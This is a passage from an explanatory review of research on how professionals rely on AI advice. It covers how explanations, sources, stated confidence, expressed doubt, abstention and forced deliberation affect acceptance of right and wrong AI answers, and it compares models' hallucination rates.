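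These experiments mostly predate today's language models, but later evidence points the same way. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage by hand, so errors may remain in the data. Paid online workers tended to gain less from AI than other participants did, which gives a little hope for professionals.

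Trials with physicians fit this pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to GPT-4 with physicians who used only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, there were 50 physicians, and those with the model scored 76% while those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access gained almost nothing from a model that was better at diagnosis than they were, whereas the physicians in Pakistan followed a similar model when it was wrong.

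*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians gained more from AI. Their diagnoses improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but physicians with AI again didn't clearly beat the AI alone. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that reached a similar conclusion.

We can't assume that a person's review will make a good AI's answers more accurate. But the person can still be useful when the AI is better on average. The comparisons cover only what the researchers measured, usually accuracy on prepared cases, and a physician also has to notice when a case doesn't fit the question put to the AI.

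The experiments may also underestimate what people could do with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 tasks and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 gave participants the right answers as they went. In those studies, people and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.12, while in the others they fell short by 0.17.

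Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the studies differed in other ways. None tested the same task with and without feedback. Feedback also isn't always enough. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments learned every patient's outcome and still believed the labels. They could see whether each patient recovered, but to judge the drug they had to compare treated patients with untreated ones.

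## Do explanations and sources help people tell good advice from bad?

Developers often add explanations to AI advice so that people can catch its mistakes. An explanation can make the answer more convincing, show how the system arrived at it, or make it easier to check. If the software that marked a small spot on a lung scan added a paragraph about why doctors worry about spots of this size, the paragraph would mainly persuade the radiologist. A heat map of the pixels that most affected the result would show something about how the software works. A picture of the same place from a scan two years earlier would let the radiologist check whether the spot has grown.

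### Why checking matters most

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. They sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the answer. In 24 it didn't, and people working with the AI outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone in only three of these. In those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also outperformed both. In the remaining five results, the explanation allowed checking, and people working with the AI outperformed both every time. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking.

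A highlighted passage can be enough to check an AI's answer to one question but not to another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. If the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the whole review, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

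If people can always recognize whether the AI's answer is right, and solve the problem themselves when it isn't, their accuracy is

$$q + (1-q)\,p$$

where *q* is the AI's accuracy and *p* is their own. In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, and reaches 82%. With the earlier figures of 80% for the professional and 88% for the AI, the result is nearly 98%, assuming independent errors. The formula leaves out the time that checking takes.

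Most checks in professional work are incomplete, which Fok and Weld illustrate with mazes. If an AI draws a path from the start to an exit, anyone can see that the maze has a solution. But if the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one doesn't answer it, because another might be closer. Checking a legal citation has the same limit, because it can't reveal a precedent that the AI left out.

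### Making the check cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Across five experiments, 731 people worked with an AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The main task was to find which of four exits was the true one. Some people saw only the AI's choice, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

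The highlighted path led people to accept wrong answers less often on large mazes, but made no clear difference on small and medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to how much effort the path saves. A small maze takes little work to solve without help, but on a large maze, following a path is much easier than finding one.

Another experiment gave people the same path in words, such as "left, up, right." They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw it highlighted, and about as many as people who got no explanation. The words and the highlighting contained the same information, so the difference probably came from the extra work of using the words. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, people accepted no wrong answers, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one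 cent.

These results fit the earlier calculation of when a check is worth the effort. But each wrong path contained an obvious mistake, a line through a wall, and the errors in a wrong diagnosis are seldom that easy to spot.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Language models usually explain their answers in fluent prose, which is harder to check than a path. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Explanations, sources and contradictions seemed to affect how much people relied on it.

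The researchers then gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. The participants didn't know that half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

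| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both, more so for right answers, but Kim and colleagues don't report a significant difference between the two increases. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

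People couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones. When Theta gave an explanation without sources, they rated how well it justified its answer at 5.52 on a scale from 1 to 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. Explanations also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. When Theta was right, 71% wanted to ask one if it gave only the answer, compared with 28% if it added an explanation. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make answers easier to check, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

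Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who ignored the links and 19.5% when no links were offered. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so clicking may explain only part of the difference. The overall benefit of offering sources is more certain, because the researchers assigned sources at random.

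Some of that benefit may have come from people treating missing sources as a warning, since 29 participants said they had rejected answers that had none. That habit won't help with a system that attaches links to everything. The links in this experiment were also real and relevant, and Kim and colleagues point out that bad sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, or roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions could explain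 the difference. None of the right answers came with a contradiction, so the experiment didn't test whether one would make people reject good advice.

Which format works best depends on how accurate the AI is. If people behaved as they did here whatever the AI's accuracy, sources alone would lead to the most right answers with a poor AI, but sources with an explanation would do better once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would get about 74% of answers right with both and 69% with sources alone. A lawyer who most fears filing a false claim might still prefer sources alone, because people accepted fewer wrong answers that way.

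### Checking facts taken from documents

Researchers and lawyers also use AI to extract facts from large collections of documents. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check the results. They gave 162 US adults 15 AI answers about details in three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third read an explanation written by a language model.

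| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last two rows are calculated from the group averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. The AI explanation saved the most time, but people who read it missed more than half of the errors. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance.

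All three groups score between about 1.8 and 2.0 on *d′*, the measure of discrimination described earlier. So they were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the AI explanation mainly made people more inclined to say yes. People who saw that explanation also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups. Yet all three groups were equally confident in their judgments.

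This was a harsh test of AI explanations. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify whatever answer it received, although it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. The participants had read that a different AI would check each answer. A model told to look for errors might have helped them more.

Paragraphs from the article seem a good compromise for simple facts such as a location, where accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the AI explanation. They also seemed to do better than people with three paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance. A few paragraphs can easily leave out part of what a summary is based on. People who saw paragraphs also rejected more right answers, perhaps because they couldn't find the evidence for them.

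### Laypeople and doctors judging skin lesions

Professionals might use explanations better than online volunteers do. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) studied both laypeople and doctors. The 623 laypeople decided whether photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, getting help on either the first or second attempt from an AI that was right on 10 of them.

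Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy with the AI's help, in percentage points:

| What laypeople saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
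| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Each row has both a larger gain and a larger loss than the one above it. Compared with the answer alone, the written explanation increased the AI's influence by about half, whether the AI was right or wrong. If all answers count equally, that increase produces a net gain when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, as it was here. But the laypeople gained because the AI was right often enough, and the explanation didn't help them notice when it was wrong.

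In one case, the AI misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, and the written explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match. Doctors look for this sign, but unusual harmless moles can have it too. A layperson could confirm that the mole was lopsided and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

The 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the disease in each image, and without help their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was 25.8 points for doctors who saw only its answer and confidence, and 17.7 for those who also read a written explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong AI answers barely changed the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the doctors' expertise.

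Xu gives a plausible reason in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. A doctor already has a diagnosis in mind and compares the explanation with their training, while a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion. In Fok and Weld's terms, medical knowledge makes the answer easier to check.

However, the accuracy figures are weak evidence for this. When doctors are right only about one time in nine, bad advice can't lower their accuracy much. A doctor who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice but is no less accurate. To detect this, researchers would have to count how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong answer.

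Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who seemed to defer to the AI more. But the study counted people as deferential if they got every image wrong that the AI got wrong, which would include people who couldn't diagnose those images themselves. Expertise probably helps, as it did among the radiologists reading mammograms, though it didn't fully protect them.

Written explanations more clearly helped the doctors match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 with no AI. A better match could help a doctor decide when to refer a patient to a specialist. Among laypeople, written explanations made the match worse when the AI was wrong.

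Other research is more favorable to explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that a model's explanations of its reasoning helped physicians catch its errors, and *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) also reports a benefit. These results are compatible with Fok and Weld's argument if the explanations pointed to something the user could examine. For instance, if a model bases a diagnosis on fluid around the lung, a radiologist can look for the fluid.

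### When seeing the reasoning leads to worse overrides

Explanations can also make people reject good advice. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (2022), DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues report a field experiment at a large multinational fashion company. Employees decided how many products to send to each store, with recommendations from either an algorithm they could understand or an opaque one that performed about equally well. When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more of the opaque algorithm's recommendations and made better decisions with it. According to MIT Sloan, the opaque algorithm was harder to question.

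DeStefano and colleagues interviewed 14 people at the company and attributed the result partly to "overconfident troubleshooting." Employees rejected recommendations from the understandable algorithm because they overestimated their understanding of the complex processes behind it.

Suppose an algorithm recommends sending 12 coats to a store, and an employee can see that it relied on last month's sales. The employee remembers that a snowstorm closed the store for three days and raises the number to 18. But the algorithm may have already accounted for the closure, or coat season may be ending. An employee who saw only the number 12 would have had less reason to change it.

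Even a real flaw in an AI's reasoning may be a poor reason to override its recommendation. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right, and the employee finds an apparent flaw in 30% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Overriding every recommendation with an apparent flaw would reject 24 right ones to catch 12 wrong ones. Most of these overrides would be justified only if flaws were more than four times as common in wrong recommendations as in right ones. Those 24 recommendations are right despite their apparent flaws, unlike the one about the lopsided mole, which was wrong even though its reasoning looked sound.

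The experiment doesn't show that opacity itself is good. DeStefano and colleagues suggest that people may accept an opaque algorithm more readily if respected coworkers helped to develop and test it, so the employees may have been trusting their coworkers. Accepting the algorithm's advice more often also helped because the algorithm was good. If it had been bad, the employees who questioned it might have done better.

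It can also help to know what information an algorithm lacks, such as the fact that some items in Alibaba's warehouses can be folded. A list of these gaps would show professionals where their own knowledge is most likely to be useful, without encouraging them to second-guess every step of the algorithm's reasoning.

### Are professionals owed reasons anyway?

One reply to these experiments is that professionals are owed reasons even if explanations don't make them more accurate, because they owe reasons to the people their decisions affect. A doctor who recommends surgery has to tell the patient why, and a patient can't weigh or dispute "the software recommended it." A judge who sends someone to jail has the same duty.

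Such a finding can still affect how much transparency is worth. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard write that the medical literature first responded to opaque AI by demanding explanations, and that several authors then suggested more explainable systems would probably be less accurate. Suppose an understandable system is right 90% of the time and an opaque one 93%. A hospital that chose the understandable system would have to justify 30 extra errors per 1,000 patients. Patients might sometimes accept those extra errors, but the hospital should at least know how many there are.

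People who are entitled to the system's reasons should get the real ones, but a language model's explanation may not contain them. Many of the people Kim and colleagues interviewed thought ChatGPT's explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers. One participant who knew the technology well objected that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation." Giving a patient such an explanation as the reason for a diagnosis could mislead them, even if the diagnosis is right.

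Fok and Weld think an explanation's accuracy about the AI's process matters less for a single decision, because an inaccurate explanation can still help someone check the answer. They find accurate explanations more useful for finding faults, auditing systems and complying with laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation. For example, if a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, its developers need to know. They can look for such faults across thousands of scans, which a radiologist with a few minutes per patient can't do.

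A hospital could therefore give doctors the evidence about each patient, and keep an accurate record of the system's reasoning for auditors and for patients who dispute a decision. Doctors would still need reasons to give their patients, but these don't have to come from the AI. The lung radiologists, for example, could explain their own diagnosis after examining the marked tissue.

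## Does it help when the AI shows doubt or declines to answer?

An AI can also show how likely its answer is to be right. A percentage is quick to read and could help a professional decide which outputs to check first. For that, the percentages need to be *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers the AI gives at 80% confidence are right.

Suppose a professional who is right 75% of the time, on easy and hard questions alike, gets 100 answers from an overconfident model:

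| Stated confidence | Answers | Right if the figures were accurate | Actually right | Professional alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 34 | 30 |
| 80% | 40 | 32 | 26 | 30 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 10 | 15 |

If the professional trusts the AI's confidence figures, they follow it whenever its confidence is above 75%. They expect 38 + 32 + 15 = 85 right decisions but get 34 + 26 + 15 = 75, the same as without the AI. If they knew that answers marked 80% were right only 65% of the time, they would follow only the answers marked 95% and get 79 decisions right.

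Researchers usually summarize such gaps as the *expected calibration error*, the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each level. Here it is

$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 15 + 0.2 \times 10 = 12 \text{ percentage points}$$

The measure ignores direction, so an underconfident model could have the same score.

A model can be perfectly calibrated without helping people decide which answers to check. For example, it could give 70% confidence for every answer and be right 70% of the time. Researchers use the *AUC* to measure how well confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that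 language models mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. This means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one has the higher figure roughly 15–30% of the time.

The problem extends beyond single answers. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that AI agents must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather more evidence or ask for help, and that standard calibration tests miss many of the errors they make in these decisions.

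### Accurate figures, same decisions

Even well-calibrated confidence figures may not improve decisions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment in which 72 online workers predicted whether people in a 1994 US census dataset earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. The workers were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Some workers also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people, and the researchers had checked that these figures were accurate.

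Workers who saw the AI's confidence figures chose its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while workers who didn't see them chose it about equally often at every confidence level. But the final predictions were no more accurate with the figures than without them.

Zhang and colleagues think this happened because people and the AI struggled with the same cases. When the AI was confident, the case was usually easy and the worker already agreed with it. When the AI was unsure, the workers were even less accurate than it was, so they gained nothing by distrusting it. The experiment was small and could have missed a modest benefit. Bansal and colleagues (2021) did find that showing an AI's confidence helped people classify text and answer questions about it. But in the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, the AI's uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate.

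### What models know and what users think they know

Language models don't usually state their confidence as a percentage, so users have to judge from the text how sure the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well they do this. In the study, 301 US participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which users normally can't see.

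The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while the estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. Readers therefore got very little of the models' internal information about which answers were wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct. Asking for more detail may therefore make a user trust an answer more even when it is wrong.

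The researchers also had the models write versions that began with wording such as "I am not sure," "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure." They looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people gave better-calibrated estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since nobody used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

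Even then, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Across these experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, theirs was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. Like the workers predicting incomes, they didn't have a better answer of their own. A lawyer who knows the relevant law, or can look it up, might gain much more from the same warning.

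### "I'm not sure, but"

Small differences in wording can have large effects on whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers to trivia questions that began with different phrases. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's," 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's," and 84% of those that began "I am sure it's." They relied on 68% even when the phrase was the fairly neutral "I would answer it's."

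*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people make better decisions when an AI expresses doubt. In the study, 404 US participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. For two groups, half of the AI's answers expressed doubt. One group saw it in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") and the other saw it worded impersonally ("It's not clear, but..."). All participants could search the internet.

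| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |

(The group without AI never saw its answers, so its 58.4% shows how often people reached the same answer on their own.)

People who used an AI that expressed doubt in the first person were clearly more accurate than those whose AI never expressed doubt. People whose AI expressed doubt impersonally showed a smaller gain, which could be due to chance. Neither group was more accurate than people who had no AI, which isn't surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

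The doubt seems to have made people more careful in general, since the researchers attached it to answers at random and it couldn't have helped by marking the wrong ones. In the first-person group, people were right about 74% of the time when the AI expressed no doubt and 76% of the time when it did. They also said they had searched the internet for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others. Being able to look things up may be why accuracy rose here but not in the income and multiple-choice experiments.

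If an accurate AI expressed doubt at random, its users would make more mistakes. Impersonal doubt reduced people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right, and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, impersonal doubt would lower their accuracy from about 89% to 80%. By the same calculation, first-person doubt would lower it from about 87% to 85%. To help users of an accurate system, the doubt has to appear mainly on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that language models of the time did this poorly.

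People may also misread the reason for the doubt. Most participants thought the AI had trouble answering the question, but a few thought it was avoiding blame or trying to seem more human. The group that saw first-person doubt was less willing to use the system in future. That reluctance may be reasonable when a system is wrong half the time, but it would be a loss if the system were reliable.

### Disclaimers, highlighted words and missing conclusions

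Many chatbots display the same warning under every answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared such a warning with two other ways to make people think before accepting an answer. The 400 participants first answered two logic questions from the American law school entrance test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw GPT-4o's advice, which was right about half the time on the logic questions, and could change their answers.

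One group saw plain advice. Another saw a reminder to verify the information. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The last group got the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the conclusion for themselves. When a person's first answer to a logic question differed from the advice, the results were:

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer left out |
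|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

The disclaimer, the highlighting and leaving out the answer all made people accept wrong advice less often. Highlighting and leaving out the answer also seemed to make them accept right advice less often, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer clearly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted.

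It is puzzling that the disclaimer helped, because it appeared under every answer and so couldn't show which ones were wrong. It may have prompted people to reread the argument, which is enough to reveal a mistake in a logic puzzle. The result could also be due to chance, since it comes from only two questions and the disclaimer didn't clearly improve the ratio for the jars. The researchers suspect that people would learn to ignore a permanent warning, as clinicians ignore frequent alerts. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one of their examples, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how they used its diagnostic advice.

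Highlighting low-probability words can mislead readers. A model may assign a low probability to a word because several others would do equally well, and a high probability to a false number. The participants knew the color meant uncertainty, but not how the researchers had measured it. They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than advice without highlighting.

Leaving out the answer made people take longer. In the jar task, it also made them less likely to use advice that would have improved their estimates, at least when the researchers counted any movement toward the advice as reliance. Some people probably didn't think the last step of the calculation was worth doing.

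Across all the groups, people's confidence in their answers to the logic questions rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they judged it correctly. Professionals may therefore be poor judges of how well they handled advice.

### When the AI gives no advice

An AI can also decline to advise on some cases, which researchers call *abstention*. Abstention could remove bad advice, and it leaves people with less advice to evaluate. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how people respond to the advice the AI still gives.

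Their 455 online participants made eight personal finance decisions on matters such as credit cards, debt and retirement. Participants rated their own financial skills, and the researchers called the top 30%, a group of 115 people, "experts." The researchers did not recruit financial professionals. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

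One group got advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when it judged its input to be beneficial. For two of the third to sixth decisions, this group saw only the message "No advice available." On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone, always recommending a good option that the person hadn't chosen. The table shows how often people accepted that advice, and how mentally demanding they later said it had been to reconcile the AI's advice with their own judgment:

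| | Advice every time | Selective advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who accepted | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others who accepted | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Burden on self-rated experts (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Burden on others (1–5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

When the AI sometimes declined to answer, the self-rated experts were more willing to accept the advice it did give. The others tended to be less willing, though that drop could be due to chance. A company that looked only at the average across all users might conclude that declining to answer had no effect.

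Someone who already has an opinion has to read each recommendation, compare it with their own reasons and decide whether to give way. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that this effort builds up and makes confident people stop engaging. Among experts whose first choice was wrong, acceptance in the group with constant advice fell from 56.7% early in the experiment to 41.4% later. With selective advice, it rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. Abstention therefore seems to have done more to prevent a decline in acceptance than to increase it, although these figures come from only 182 decisions.

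The evidence that burden explains the result is weaker than the paper suggests. Lower burden raised the experts' acceptance by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, a small part of the 15-point difference. Almost no effect of abstention remained after accounting for burden, but this is an average over experts and non-experts, who responded in opposite directions. Participants also reported the burden only at the end, so those who had accepted the advice may have remembered it as easier to deal with.

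The comparison group was also unusual because its AI always recommended switching where the selective AI was silent, even if the person had already chosen a good option. The experts may have tired of these needless suggestions rather than of advice in general. The researchers found no sign that experts who had met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but with so few experts they could easily have missed an effect.

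The AI's advice was always good, and the researchers chose at random when it would be silent. The experiment therefore shows how people react to selective advice, but not whether an AI's silence protects them from wrong advice. If the later advice had been wrong, the experts' greater willingness to accept it would have done harm.

People's opinion of their own skill predicted how they responded when the AI declined to answer, but their actual accuracy didn't. The researchers infer that confident professionals would probably respond as the self-rated experts did. That is plausible, and it fits the hospital radiologists who stopped engaging with an AI that commented on every scan. But the experiment lasted only 15 minutes and no real money depended on the decisions, so its conditions were very different from a hospital's.

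In a hospital, withholding a result could also be dangerous if the radiologist can't tell that it was withheld. A radiologist who sees no mark on a scan may take it as an all-clear, when the software gave no result because its confidence was too low. The screen would have to distinguish between "nothing found" and "no advice."

### How often do current models guess?

Declining to answer works best if an AI can tell which of its answers are wrong, and the AUC scores suggest that language models can do this only partly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time, whose developers want to cut that to 5% by having it decline when it is least sure. The model would have to withhold more than half of its right answers, so a user who asked 100 questions would get fewer than 40 answers. The paper, from May 2026, found that most leading models rarely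 declined.

Models now differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. *All evaluations*, by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, includes a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly that it answers wrongly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

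To see what these rates mean for a user, suppose that each model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly. (Their real scores differ.)

| Model | Guesses when it lacks the right answer | Wrong answers given | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | about 24 | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | about 4 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | about 2 | 97% |

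A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model can answer many questions correctly, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. In early September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The rate also doesn't show how many of the questions a model declined it could have answered correctly. A lawyer looking for possible leads might prefer a model that guesses, but one that declines is better for checking a filing deadline.

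A user can't tell from one answer whether a model guessed or how often it guesses. A guessed date looks just like a remembered one, and a single right answer is weak evidence that a model rarely guesses, because even the models that guess most are usually right when they answer. Asking the same question again exposes some guesses, but not the mistakes a model makes every time.

Professionals can get a rough idea of a model's habits by asking it about obscure facts in their own field that they already know. At the rates above, out of 20 such questions that a model fails to answer correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would give a wrong guess on about 12 and Gemini 4 Argon on about one. The rates could be quite different for a particular lawyer's or doctor's questions, and they may change with a new version of the model.

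## Which training and working arrangements improve reliance?

Employers can change how people work with an AI without changing its output. One way is to make people think about a case before they see the AI's answer. Researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing functions*. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgments.

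### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested forced deliberation on 199 US online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, while others had to choose first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient:

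| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | | 64% | 48% |

The second row, calculated from the first and third, suggests that forced deliberation made people reject some good advice along with the bad. By a rough calculation, *d′*, which measures how well people tell right suggestions from wrong ones, rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. This was somewhat better but still poor. When the AI was wrong, they also did much worse than people who had no AI.

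Overall accuracy hardly changed because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. If people behaved the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, forced deliberation would improve their results only if the AI was right less than about 80% of the time. With a more accurate AI, they would make more mistakes by rejecting good advice than they would prevent by rejecting bad advice.

Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures that improve appropriate reliance. That is fair if the aim is to reduce overreliance, but an employer who wants more correct decisions overall might see no benefit.

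People who had to deliberate rated the system as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Forced deliberation also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than it helped others. On the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, it raised their accuracy when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the others, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Deliberating also takes time, which is a problem especially for people as busy as the breast radiologists.

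### Does it matter whether the doctor or the AI goes first?

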